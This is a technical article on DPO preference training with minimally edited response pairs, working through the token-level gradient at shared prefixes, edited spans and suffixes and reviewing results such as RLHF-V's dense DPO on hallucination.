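# Minimally edited rejected responses and token-level contrast in preference training

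## Preference pairs that differ by a small edit

Developers first train large language models on very large collections of text, then train them further so that their answers suit users. Much of this later training relies on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, a chosen response that a person or another model has judged to be better and a rejected response judged to be worse. The practice remains common. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on more than 100,000 such pairs, which cover writing, instruction following and safety.

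In most preference pairs, the two answers are written separately and share little beyond their subject. Some researchers instead make one answer by changing a few words in the other, hoping the model will learn from just those words. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and their disagreement centers on how the training loss behaves when the two texts are nearly identical.

### Tokens, pairs and the DPO loss

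A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

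$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an answer has one term for each token.

Suppose a user asks about Apollo 11. The chosen response is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 and returned to Earth four days later", and the rejected response changes only 1969 to 1968. Real tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may split a year into pieces, but for simplicity this example counts each word or number as one token. Each response then has fifteen tokens, and fourteen of them are the same in both.

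Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the human judgements, so that it scores answers roughly as people would, and then trains the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the first stage. The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, on which the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Now take a model that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a reference model. The best such model $\pi^*$ has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

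$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. What remains is the margin,

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

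and the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right].$$

The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before preference training, and it stays frozen. With a large $\beta$, a slight departure from the reference produces a large margin, so the loss flattens out before the model drifts as far as it can with a small $\beta$.

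The loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, as in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The margin and the loss are the same if the probability of the chosen response halves while that of the rejected response drops to an eighth of its starting value.

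### One label for many tokens

Written out token by token, the margin is

$$m=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}.$$

Each token has its own term, all the terms carry equal weight, and the label applies only to their total. Credit assignment, working out which tokens made one answer better than the other, is therefore left to indirect inference, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenRatio*. Reading each term as the reward its token earned is at best a useful convention. *Se-DPO* (2026), which uses these terms to estimate token credit, concedes that this reading is not unique, because reward can be shifted from one token to a later one without changing the total.

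In an ordinary preference pair, the loss does not identify which tokens make the rejected response worse. Suppose the rejected response is "The crew of Apollo 11 reached the lunar surface in 1968 and splashed down four days afterwards". Only the year is wrong, but the loss will also fall if the model becomes less likely to write "lunar surface" or "splashed down". Training on enough varied pairs may correct this, but that takes data. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in longer answers, where DPO penalises valid facts and correct intermediate calculations along with the error that spoiled the result.

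An annotator may also have more than one reason for a label. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted in *RLHF-V* that annotators often have to choose between two long answers that each have merits and flaws. The dataset then records only which answer they chose, so their reasons are lost.

### Two directions of editing

A minimally edited pair is a preference pair in which one answer is made by changing a small part of the other. The run of tokens that differs is the edited span, the identical text before it is the shared prefix, and the identical text after it is the shared suffix. In the Apollo pair, the edited span is one token, and the prefix and suffix are seven tokens each. The prefix terms cancel in the margin because the same tokens follow the same prompt in both answers. The suffix terms don't necessarily cancel, because the two suffixes follow different years.

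An editor can correct a flawed answer and use the corrected version as the chosen response, or add an error to a good answer and use the altered version as the rejected response. Both methods can produce the same two texts, but the origin of the error affects what the pair can teach. Suppose the correct year is 1969. If the model wrote 1968 and an editor corrected it, the rejected response is on-policy (sampled from the model being trained), and the pair records a mistake the model really makes. If the model wrote 1969 and an editor changed it to 1968, the chosen response is the model's own, and the model may never have been inclined to make the mistake.

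Human editors mostly correct errors in a model's output. Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the faulty segments in a model's descriptions of images. Translators already make such corrections in their ordinary work, and *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses the machine translation as the rejected response and the human's corrected version as the chosen one. Before preference training, the translation model gave the corrected version the higher average log-probability in only 52 to 59 per cent of pairs, for translation from English into German and Russian. This is close to chance, so the labels carried information that the model's probabilities largely lacked.

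A stronger model can make the corrections instead. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to improve answers by the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, also used a GPT-4 model, but gave it an existing preference pair. The model rewrote only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the chosen response as a guide.

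People can also mark the faults in an answer and leave the rewriting to a model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the spans they liked and disliked in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked their reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each version is paired with the next, so an answer with five disliked spans gives five pairs. Marking added little time: annotators spent 455 seconds on two answers, against 419 for ranking them without marks. But different annotators hardly ever marked the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to people objecting to different things, which is plausible, since nobody had asked for a complete list of faults. A mark therefore shows where one reader objected, and another reader might have marked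 a different span.

A model usually makes the edits that damage a good response. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to spoil its own correct solutions to mathematical problems, step by step, by replacing, swapping or deleting something, which changed about ten tokens in each step. They reasoned that almost any alteration to a number or symbol breaks a calculation, so even a small model can plant an error reliably. When Jiang and colleagues had their editor degrade the chosen response instead of improving the rejected one, the trained model did notably worse, which they attributed to the editor's difficulty with degrading responses. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Xu and colleagues told the model which kinds of error to plant and also trained on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

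Recent work has used looser pairs, in which the two responses are only guaranteed to match up to the edit. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that finds the first place where a model's reasoning violates an instruction and replaces a span that averages fewer than two tokens. The editor can be a script that checks a formal rule, a language model, or a combination of the two. The model then continues from the corrected text. Yakovleva and colleagues train directly on the corrected tokens. They also formulate a DPO version, but leave comparing the two methods to later work.

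### How small an edit is

Researchers mostly measure the size of an edit by Levenshtein distance or Jaccard overlap. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It can be counted in characters or in tokens, and the two counts are not comparable. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both answers, divided by the number that occur in at least one. The Apollo pair has a Levenshtein distance of 1 in both characters and tokens. Its two answers share 14 of their 16 distinct tokens, so the Jaccard overlap is 14/16, or 0.875.

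Ordinary pairs differ much more. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found an average distance of 427 tokens between paired answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and 542 tokens when one answer came from each of two other models. But answers can also differ widely when one is meant to be a minimal revision of the other. The revisions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues collected had an average overlap of 43 per cent with the originals and a distance of 1,108 characters, compared with 39 per cent and 1,258 characters for two answers sampled independently from the same model. The researchers call the contrast in their revisions better "by a wide margin", which seems generous for this comparison.

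Some researchers check that each edit is small. Xu and colleagues kept a damaged step only if its Levenshtein distance from the original fell below a threshold. CH-Wang and colleagues applied a similar check to their chains of rewrites and regenerated any chain in which a single step contained several separate edits.

Neither measure shows whether an edit changes the meaning. Replacing "four" with "4" in the chosen response preserves the meaning, but it gives the same token distance (1) and overlap (0.875) as the false year. Its character distance is even larger, at 4 against 1. Swapping "Moon" and "Earth" makes the spacecraft land on the Earth and return to the Moon, but the Jaccard overlap is 1 because the measure ignores order. Huang and Goyal object to edit distance because it doesn't separate the differences a model ought to learn from noise. They therefore add a separate estimate of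 the useful difference, the gap between the scores that a reward model gives to the two answers.

### Three views of the edited pair

Yu et al. and D'Oosterlinck et al. favor small edits because they isolate the reason for the preference. If the two answers differ only in the year, the training signal cannot come from incidental differences in style or length, and it should favor the token that makes the preferred answer better.

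*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to worry that training on near-identical pairs can instead lower the chosen response's probability, even as its margin over the rejected response grows. This effect is called likelihood displacement. It depends on how similar the two responses are in the model's internal representations, not on the edit distance between them, but two sentences that differ only in a year may well be similar in that sense too.

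Standard DPO gives every token in an answer equal weight, however the pair was made. Jiang et al. and Dutulescu et al. change the loss rather than the pair, adding token weights that make some tokens count more than others.

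## What the DPO gradient does to an edited pair

A calculation can settle part of this disagreement, because the DPO loss is simple enough to differentiate by hand. Training lowers the loss by moving the model's parameters a small step against the gradient. For a single pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

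The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is one number for the whole pair, so it scales every token's contribution equally. Any differences between tokens come from the terms inside the bracket. The factor shrinks as the margin grows; with $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls from 0.05 at a margin of 0 to about 0.012 at a margin of 2.

### The prefix cancels

Write the chosen response as a prefix $a$, an edited span $e^+$ and a suffix $s$, and the rejected response as $a$, $e^-$ and $s$. Let $\rho(u\mid c)$ stand for $\log\pi_\theta(u\mid c)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid c)$, the log-probability ratio of a piece of text $u$ after a context $c$. The prefix term $\rho(a\mid x)$ is common to both answers and cancels, which leaves

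$$m=\beta\left[\rho(e^+\mid x,a)-\rho(e^-\mid x,a)\right]+\beta\left[\rho(s\mid x,a,e^+)-\rho(s\mid x,a,e^-)\right].$$

The shared prefix cancels exactly from the loss at every point in training, for any model that processes text from left to right. It therefore adds nothing to the gradient. Two separately written answers usually diverge within a few words, so almost all of their tokens stay in the loss.

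The cancellation also has a drawback. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that a model may assign low probability to some correct tokens in the prefix, and DPO then does nothing to raise it. For example, a pair that differs only in the year carries no direct signal about whether to write "landed" or "crashed".

### The push at the edited token

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. If the token in the text is $k$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is $\mathbb{1}[v=k]-p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of $v$ and $\mathbb{1}[v=k]$ is 1 if $v$ is $k$ and 0 otherwise. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the DPO gradient with respect to a single logit in this form,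 multiplied by the factor common to the pair.

At the year in the Apollo pair, both answers have the same context and therefore the same logits. Let $c$ be the chosen token and $r$ the rejected one. The difference between their gradients is

$$\left(\mathbb{1}[v=c]-p_v\right)-\left(\mathbb{1}[v=r]-p_v\right)=\mathbb{1}[v=c]-\mathbb{1}[v=r].$$

The probabilities cancel, so apart from the common factor, the push is plus one on the logit of 1969, minus one on that of 1968, and zero on every other. In ordinary training on correct text, the push on the right token is $1-p$, which shrinks as the model becomes confident. Under DPO, the push at the edit weakens only as the margin grows, regardless of the model's confidence in the token.

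Other tokens still change in probability, because all the probabilities must add up to one. If the chosen token's logit rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and the rejected token's falls by the same amount, the log-probability of the chosen token changes by $\varepsilon(1-p_c+p_r)$, that of the rejected token by $-\varepsilon(1+p_c-p_r)$, and that of every other token by $\varepsilon(p_r-p_c)$. Suppose the model gives the chosen token, 1969, a probability of 0.7 and the rejected token, 1968, a probability of 0.2. Then the log-probability of 1969 rises by $0.5\varepsilon$ and that of every other token falls. If those probabilities are swapped, the log-probability of 1969 rises by $1.5\varepsilon$, but that of every token other than these two also rises by $0.5\varepsilon$, including false years such as 1967. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) obtain the same expression for the chosen token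 in the appendix of *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, although the theorem in their main text has the signs of the two probabilities reversed.

The calculation so far assumes that training can set the logits directly. A real model computes each logit from a hidden state vector, which encodes the context, and the token's output vector. Yuan and colleagues considered one-token answers from a model that spreads its probability evenly over several candidates. In this setting, if training changes only the output vectors, the chosen token's probability still rises and the rejected token's still falls. Razin and colleagues show that if the hidden state can also change, the chosen token's probability may fall when the two tokens' output vectors are sufficiently alike.

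The plus-one, minus-one result also covers only the first token that differs. In a longer edited span, every later token has a different context in each answer. Each of these tokens is then pushed in its own context by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, upward if it is in the chosen answer and downward if it is in the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues found that during DPO training the first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability and the later tokens had much higher probabilities. The start of a span often makes the rest highly predictable. Most of the downward push therefore falls near the start of the error.

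Deletions have an odder effect: the gradient pushes down a good word. Suppose the chosen response has "landed safely on the Moon" and the rejected response omits "safely". The responses first differ after "landed", where the chosen one has "safely" and the rejected one has "on". The gradient therefore pushes down "on" at that position, even though the same word appears one place later in the chosen response.

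### The suffix does not cancel

Suppose the model gives the suffix token "returned" a probability of 0.9 after the right year, 1969, and 0.6 after the wrong one, 1968. The chosen response pushes the token's logit up by $1-0.9=0.1$ in the first context, and the rejected response pushes it down by $1-0.6=0.4$ in the second.

If the model kept the two contexts entirely separate, "returned" would become more likely after 1969 and less likely after 1968, which would be harmless. If it represented them alike, both pushes would act on the same parameters, and the net push would be $0.1-0.4=-0.3$. Training would then make "returned" less likely, even though it is correct and appears in the chosen response. The other tokens at that position would receive a combined push of $+0.3$.

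Real models lie somewhere between these cases. A model that represented the two contexts identically would give "returned" the same probability in both, and the pushes would cancel. To see how much similarity does damage, suppose training changes only the output vectors, and the two hidden states have equal length and cosine similarity $\kappa$. (A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) The logit of "returned" after 1969 then changes in proportion to $0.1-0.4\kappa$, so it falls whenever $\kappa$ is above 0.25. Two contexts that differ in a single year are probably much more alike than that.

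Yuan and colleagues prove a general version for a one-token edit in the middle of an answer. To first order, the log-probabilities of the chosen response's tokens stay the same before the edit, rise at the edit and fall after it. The proof of the fall assumes that the two contexts share the update, that each suffix token is at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and that every alternative is at most as likely. By the same formula, if a single alternative has all the remaining probability at the position of "returned", the chosen response loses 0.06 there for each unit of step size, compared with the 0.5 it gained at the year when the model already preferred 1969. If all seven suffix tokens in the Apollo pair behaved like this, the total loss after the edit would be 0.42, and with nine such tokens the chosen response as a whole would lose probability.

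The second assumption is natural when an editor plants an error in a good answer, because the suffix was written to follow the correct text. It is less natural when someone corrects a model's own mistake, a case the theorem does not cover. The model wrote that suffix after the error, so the suffix may well fit the error better. If "returned" has a probability of 0.6 after the right year and 0.9 after the wrong one, the net push on a shared representation is 0.3 upward. By this reasoning, the two directions of editing can have opposite effects on the suffix, even when they produce pairs that look the same.

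*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) describes another possible outcome, in which DPO wastes the shared tokens instead of harming them. When a token occurs in both answers, DPO pushes it up in one and down in the other, and the two signals may cancel in the parameters even if the contexts differ. This should be right wherever the token's two probabilities are nearly equal, as they will be for words that grammar or format dictates. For example, "Earth" is hardly less likely after "returned to" in a sentence about 1968. The harm is larger in a worked calculation, where later steps depend on the number that the editor changed.

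### Twenty nats on two tokens

The margin is a sum over tokens, and the loss depends only on the total. Suppose training brings a pair to a margin of 2, where the push has weakened to about a quarter of its initial strength. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two log-probability ratios must differ by 20 nats. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

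If two separately written answers contain a hundred tokens in total and all contribute equally to a 20-nat margin, each token's log-probability must change by 0.2 nats. Each chosen token then becomes about 22 per cent more likely and each rejected token about 18 per cent less likely. If the whole margin has to come from the two edited tokens, each log-probability must change by 10 nats, which changes the token's probability by a factor of about 22,000.

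The two logits move by ten nats each, in opposite directions. The log-probabilities cannot move so evenly, because no probability can exceed one. If 1969 starts at a probability of 0.2, it can gain at most 1.6 nats. The other 18.4 must come from 1968, whose probability has to fall by a factor of nearly a hundred million. So even when the pair works as intended, most of the margin comes from making the wrong token less likely rather than making the right one more likely. A larger $\beta$ reduces the required change. At 0.5, the value in Fodeh and colleagues' main configuration, the same margin requires 4 nats instead of 20.

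Part of the 20 nats can come from the suffix. Raising the suffix probabilities in the chosen response adds little, since a token at 0.9 can gain only about 0.1 nats. Lowering them in the rejected response can add much more. If the model halves the probability of each of the seven suffix tokens after 1968, it gains 4.9 nats, almost a quarter of the total. It has then learned that a sentence containing the wrong year should not go on to mention the return to Earth. This lowers the loss as effectively as learning the date, though it isn't what the edit was meant to teach.

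An edited pair's gradient can also be concentrated on a few tokens without being large at each step. Jiang and colleagues divided 60,000 ordinary preference pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained Llama-3-8B on each group with DPO. The average gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, rose from 3.31 in the group with the most similar answers to 13.00 in the group with the least similar. This fits the algebra, since more terms cancel when the answers are similar. But even the most similar group had an edit distance of 0.57 on a normalised scale, far from a one-word edit, and the groups may have differed in other ways. An edited pair may thus produce a small gradient at each step and still require a very large change at a few tokens before its loss is low.

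### Gradient dilution and preferred-token erosion

Fodeh and colleagues analyse the gradient after the first difference for a kind of answer in which small edits are common. Their models extract facts from patients' messages and scientific texts, and write them as records in JSON, a data format full of braces, quotation marks and repeated field names. A rejected response may differ from the chosen one in a single label. From the first difference onward, they separate the critical tokens, which determine whether the extracted facts are right, from the punctuation and field names around them. The bracket in the DPO gradient is then a sum of two parts,

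$$G_{\text{crit}}+G_{\text{non}}.$$

The paper uses "gradient dilution" to mean the share of the update that goes to the second part. The field names after the edit are suffix tokens, so their gradients need not cancel, and there are many of them. Critical tokens averaged only 20.0 per cent of the answer in the clinical dataset and 13.4 per cent in the scientific one.

These counts overstate the problem, because tokens do not contribute equally. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient a token produces on the logits at its position has a total absolute size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A closing brace with a probability of 0.999 contributes 0.002, while the edited position contributes 2, as much as a thousand such braces. *ConfPO* (2025) also measured consistently smaller gradients for tokens predicted with high confidence, in both chosen and rejected responses.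 Fodeh and colleagues' own plots show that a visible part of the gradient in DPO and related methods falls on punctuation and field names. Dilution therefore does occur, but probably mainly where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

In a list of records, those uncertain places are often the labels of later records. These labels are critical in Fodeh and colleagues' scheme because a wrong one would make the answer wrong. But if the editor changed only the first label, the later ones are identical in both answers and can't be what makes one better. A gradient that falls on critical tokens may therefore still miss the token that makes the difference in a given pair.

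Preferred-token erosion is a fall in the probability of a token in the chosen response while the margin grows. Suppose one update raises the log-probability of "1969" by 1 nat, lowers that of "1968" by 1 nat, and lowers that of "returned" after "1969" by 0.3 nats. If nothing else changes, the margin still grows by 0.17 and the loss falls. The chosen response gains 0.7 nats overall, so this is not likelihood displacement, which concerns the response's total probability. Erosion can go unnoticed because developers often monitor only that total. Fodeh and colleagues worry most about erosion on rare labels, where their models are least confident to begin with.

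### When both answers move together

Yuan and colleagues study the same problem for whole answers, under the name gradient entanglement. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected response. After one small step of DPO, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right),$$

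$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the step size times the pair's common factor. The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions, and negative when they point in opposing ones. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative. To this approximation the margin always grows, whatever happens to either answer.

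The chosen response's log-probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if the inner product of their gradients is smaller than both squared lengths. Both responses become less likely if it exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, with the rejected one falling further, and both become more likely if it exceeds $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which favours a joint fall. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on ordinary pairs of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to fall together. Entanglement can therefore occur in ordinary pairs too, but shared text makes it more likely because identical tokens in similar contexts have similar gradients.

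For an edited pair, the formula also brings the prefix back. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, and let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be those of the remaining text in each answer. The change in the chosen response becomes

$$C\left(\langle g_a,\,b^+-b^-\rangle+\langle b^+,\,b^+-b^-\rangle\right).$$

The first term is the change in the prefix. The gradient doesn't push on any prefix token directly, but its push on the year changes parameters that also affect the prefix tokens' probabilities. The term is the same for both answers, so it cannot affect the margin, and the loss doesn't prevent it from being negative. Yuan and colleagues analyze answers that differ only in their last token and conclude that a long prefix makes the two answers' probabilities more likely to rise or fall together. Placing the edit at the very end of an answer therefore removes the problem of the suffix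 but not that of the prefix.

A 2024 experiment tested the theory on the 2019 model GPT-2 small, which was trained to classify the sentiment of short messages. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected response the wrong one. In one dataset, the response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". In two others, both responses had the same words after the label, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response gained probability only in the single-word dataset. It lost some with the short suffix and more with the long one. In a fourth dataset, which had words on both sides of the label, the gradients of the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some of the words shared by both responses were almost parallel.

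These results support the prediction that a longer suffix does more harm, but they do not confirm the exact condition. With both suffixes, the measured inner product was small enough that the chosen response's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a developer cannot use the inequality to predict whether a particular pair will do harm.

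More recent work links entanglement to shared tokens in larger models. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 vocabulary entries accounted for 85.9 per cent of the tokens shared within pairs in a widely used dialogue dataset. Entries this frequent are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks. When Saini and colleagues left such tokens out of the calculation, the chosen and rejected gradients became less parallel at every checkpoint they measured. This would probably help less with a minimally edited pair, whose answers also share nouns, names and numbers.

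The balance between the two answers can also be changed in the loss. If the loss gives the chosen gradient a weight $d^+$ and the rejected gradient a weight $d^-$, the chosen response rises as long as

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\le\frac{d^+}{d^-}\lVert g^+\rVert^2.$$

DPO sets the weights equal. Adding a log-likelihood term increases $d^+$, which makes it easier for the chosen response to become more likely but harder for the rejected response to become less likely, because the condition for the rejected response contains the inverse ratio. Yuan and colleagues observe that dividing each gradient by its norm satisfies both conditions.

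### Location and cause

In an edited pair, the first differing token contributes to the gradient at full strength, and the suffix contributes to the extent that the model is unsure of the words there. The shared prefix contributes nothing, although training may still change its probability. This pattern depends only on the two texts and the model's probabilities, not on why one answer is better. Swapping the labels would reverse the gradient's sign at every position but leave its size unchanged.

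Credit assignment therefore depends on the editor. A small edit narrows down the reason for the preference only if the person or model making it changes the right thing and nothing else. Suppose an editor corrects 1968 to 1969 and also changes "4 days" to "four days" to follow a house style. Both edits enter the loss, and DPO cannot distinguish the factual correction from the style change. A single edit leaves less room for confusion, but it may still not address what a reader would have objected to.

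The gradient at one position is also a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere. Raising 1969 over 1968 in this sentence might teach the date of the landing, or it might only make 1968 less likely in any sentence about space. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a relevant experiment using handmade variants of the chosen response, with synonyms, paraphrases or changed punctuation. A training update on the original pair made these variants more likely too, although they were not in the pair. This spread is usually welcome, since a model that learned only the exact wording of its training data would be of little use. In a minimally edited pair, however, the rejected response is itself a slight variant of the chosen one, and training has to make it less likely.

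## The case that small edits direct credit to the right tokens

In 2023, Yu and colleagues applied the argument for small edits to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. These models often mention things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. The argument suits this error well because it often takes up only a few words of an otherwise sound description, and anyone who can see the picture can find it.

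### Behaviour, bias and wording

Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people actually prefer, such as describing only what is there. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning any feature that happens to accompany the chosen responses but isn't why people chose them, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. The equation is a way of sorting differences between responses, and nobody can compute its terms.

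Random differences in wording favour neither answer, so they average out over enough pairs, but training needs more data as a result. A bias consistently favours one answer, so more data reinforces it, and the model may lower its loss by producing the favoured feature instead of the intended behaviour. If the two answers differ only in the fault, training should therefore need fewer pairs, and the model should have no such shortcut to learn.

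This again depends on an editor who finds the fault and changes nothing else, and the changed words must also contain the fault. Suppose a description of an empty street ends with "There is also a man at the corner", and an annotator deletes the sentence. The responses first differ where the chosen one has the token that ends an answer and the rejected one has "There". DPO therefore pushes up the logit for ending the answer and pushes down the logit for "There". It also pushes down "man", but only in a context where the model has already begun another sentence. The model might learn from this pair not to invent people, or to stop sooner.

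### Correcting the model's own descriptions

Yu and colleagues gathered 1,400 prompts, some from an existing training set and some written by GPT-4, and had the open model Muffin answer them. Muffin was built on Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model from early 2023. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in place. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2 per cent of the corrections, positions 20.3, numbers 16.5, attributes such as colour 10.0 and actions 5.3; the rest were miscellaneous.

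Correction also supplies the right answer when every response is wrong, which ranking cannot do. If two descriptions both misread a clock, ranking them doesn't provide the right time, but an annotator who corrects one has to write it down.

To make more of the edits, Yu and colleagues changed the loss as well, in a method they call dense DPO. It replaces the log-probability of each response with a weighted average over its tokens,

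$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|,$$

where $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ the set of edited ones, and $\gamma$ the token weight of an edited token. They set $\gamma$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0.5. In a response of 64 tokens with six edited, the edited tokens have 6/64 or 9 per cent of the total weight under plain DPO. Under dense DPO they have 30/88, or 34 per cent.

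These shares exaggerate the change. The shared prefix cancels under plain DPO, so the edited tokens already had far more than 9 per cent of the gradient.

The divisor $N$ is there to stop longer responses from getting higher scores, but it has side effects. Let $N^+$ and $N^-$ be its values for the chosen and rejected response. The shared prefix $a$ now contributes

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{N^+}-\frac{1}{N^-}\right)\rho(a\mid x)$$

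to the margin, which is zero only if the two divisors are equal. Suppose the annotator deletes a six-token phrase from a 64-token response. Then $N^+$ is 58 and $N^-$ is 88, and the bracket comes to about 0.006, a tenth of the weight on each deleted token. A prefix of thirty tokens would together weigh as much as three deleted ones. Here the sign is positive, so training raises the probability of the correct words before the error, which plain DPO leaves unprotected. But if the correction has more tokens than the error it replaces, the sign flips, and training pushes those correct words down.

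The divisor also weakens the whole signal. In the margin, dense DPO multiplies an edited token's log-probability by $0.5\times5/88$, about 0.028, while plain DPO with the same $\beta$ would multiply it by 0.5. The model therefore has to change much more before the loss on a pair is low. Unless the two runs used different values of $\beta$, comparing dense DPO with plain DPO tests this change of scale as well as the token weights.

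### What the corrections achieved

Before any preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on a large set of short, human-written answers to questions about pictures. Their code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*, provides this tuned model as the starting checkpoint, so the gain from the edited pairs is relative to the tuned model, not Muffin itself. The table shows the percentage of 146 test responses in which annotators found each kind of error. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

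| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 74.7 (109) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Visual questions only | 65.1 (95) | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Visual questions, then edited pairs with plain DPO | 57.5 (84) | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Visual questions, then edited pairs with dense DPO | 55.5 (81) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

On balance, 28 responses went from faulty to clean. The visual questions account for fourteen of these, the edited pairs under plain DPO for eleven, and the new loss, dense DPO, for three. Three responses are too few to show an advantage for dense DPO, though Yu and colleagues interpret them that way. A rate measured on 146 items has a standard error of about four percentage points, and dense DPO did worse than plain DPO on number errors. It was also two points better on a benchmark of 96 questions, but those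 questions make up most of the same 146 items. In another ablation, randomly cropping the training pictures, which can cut a described object out of view, raised the overall rate of faulty responses to 59.6 per cent but lowered the rate of object errors to 18.5 per cent, which shows how much these figures can vary.

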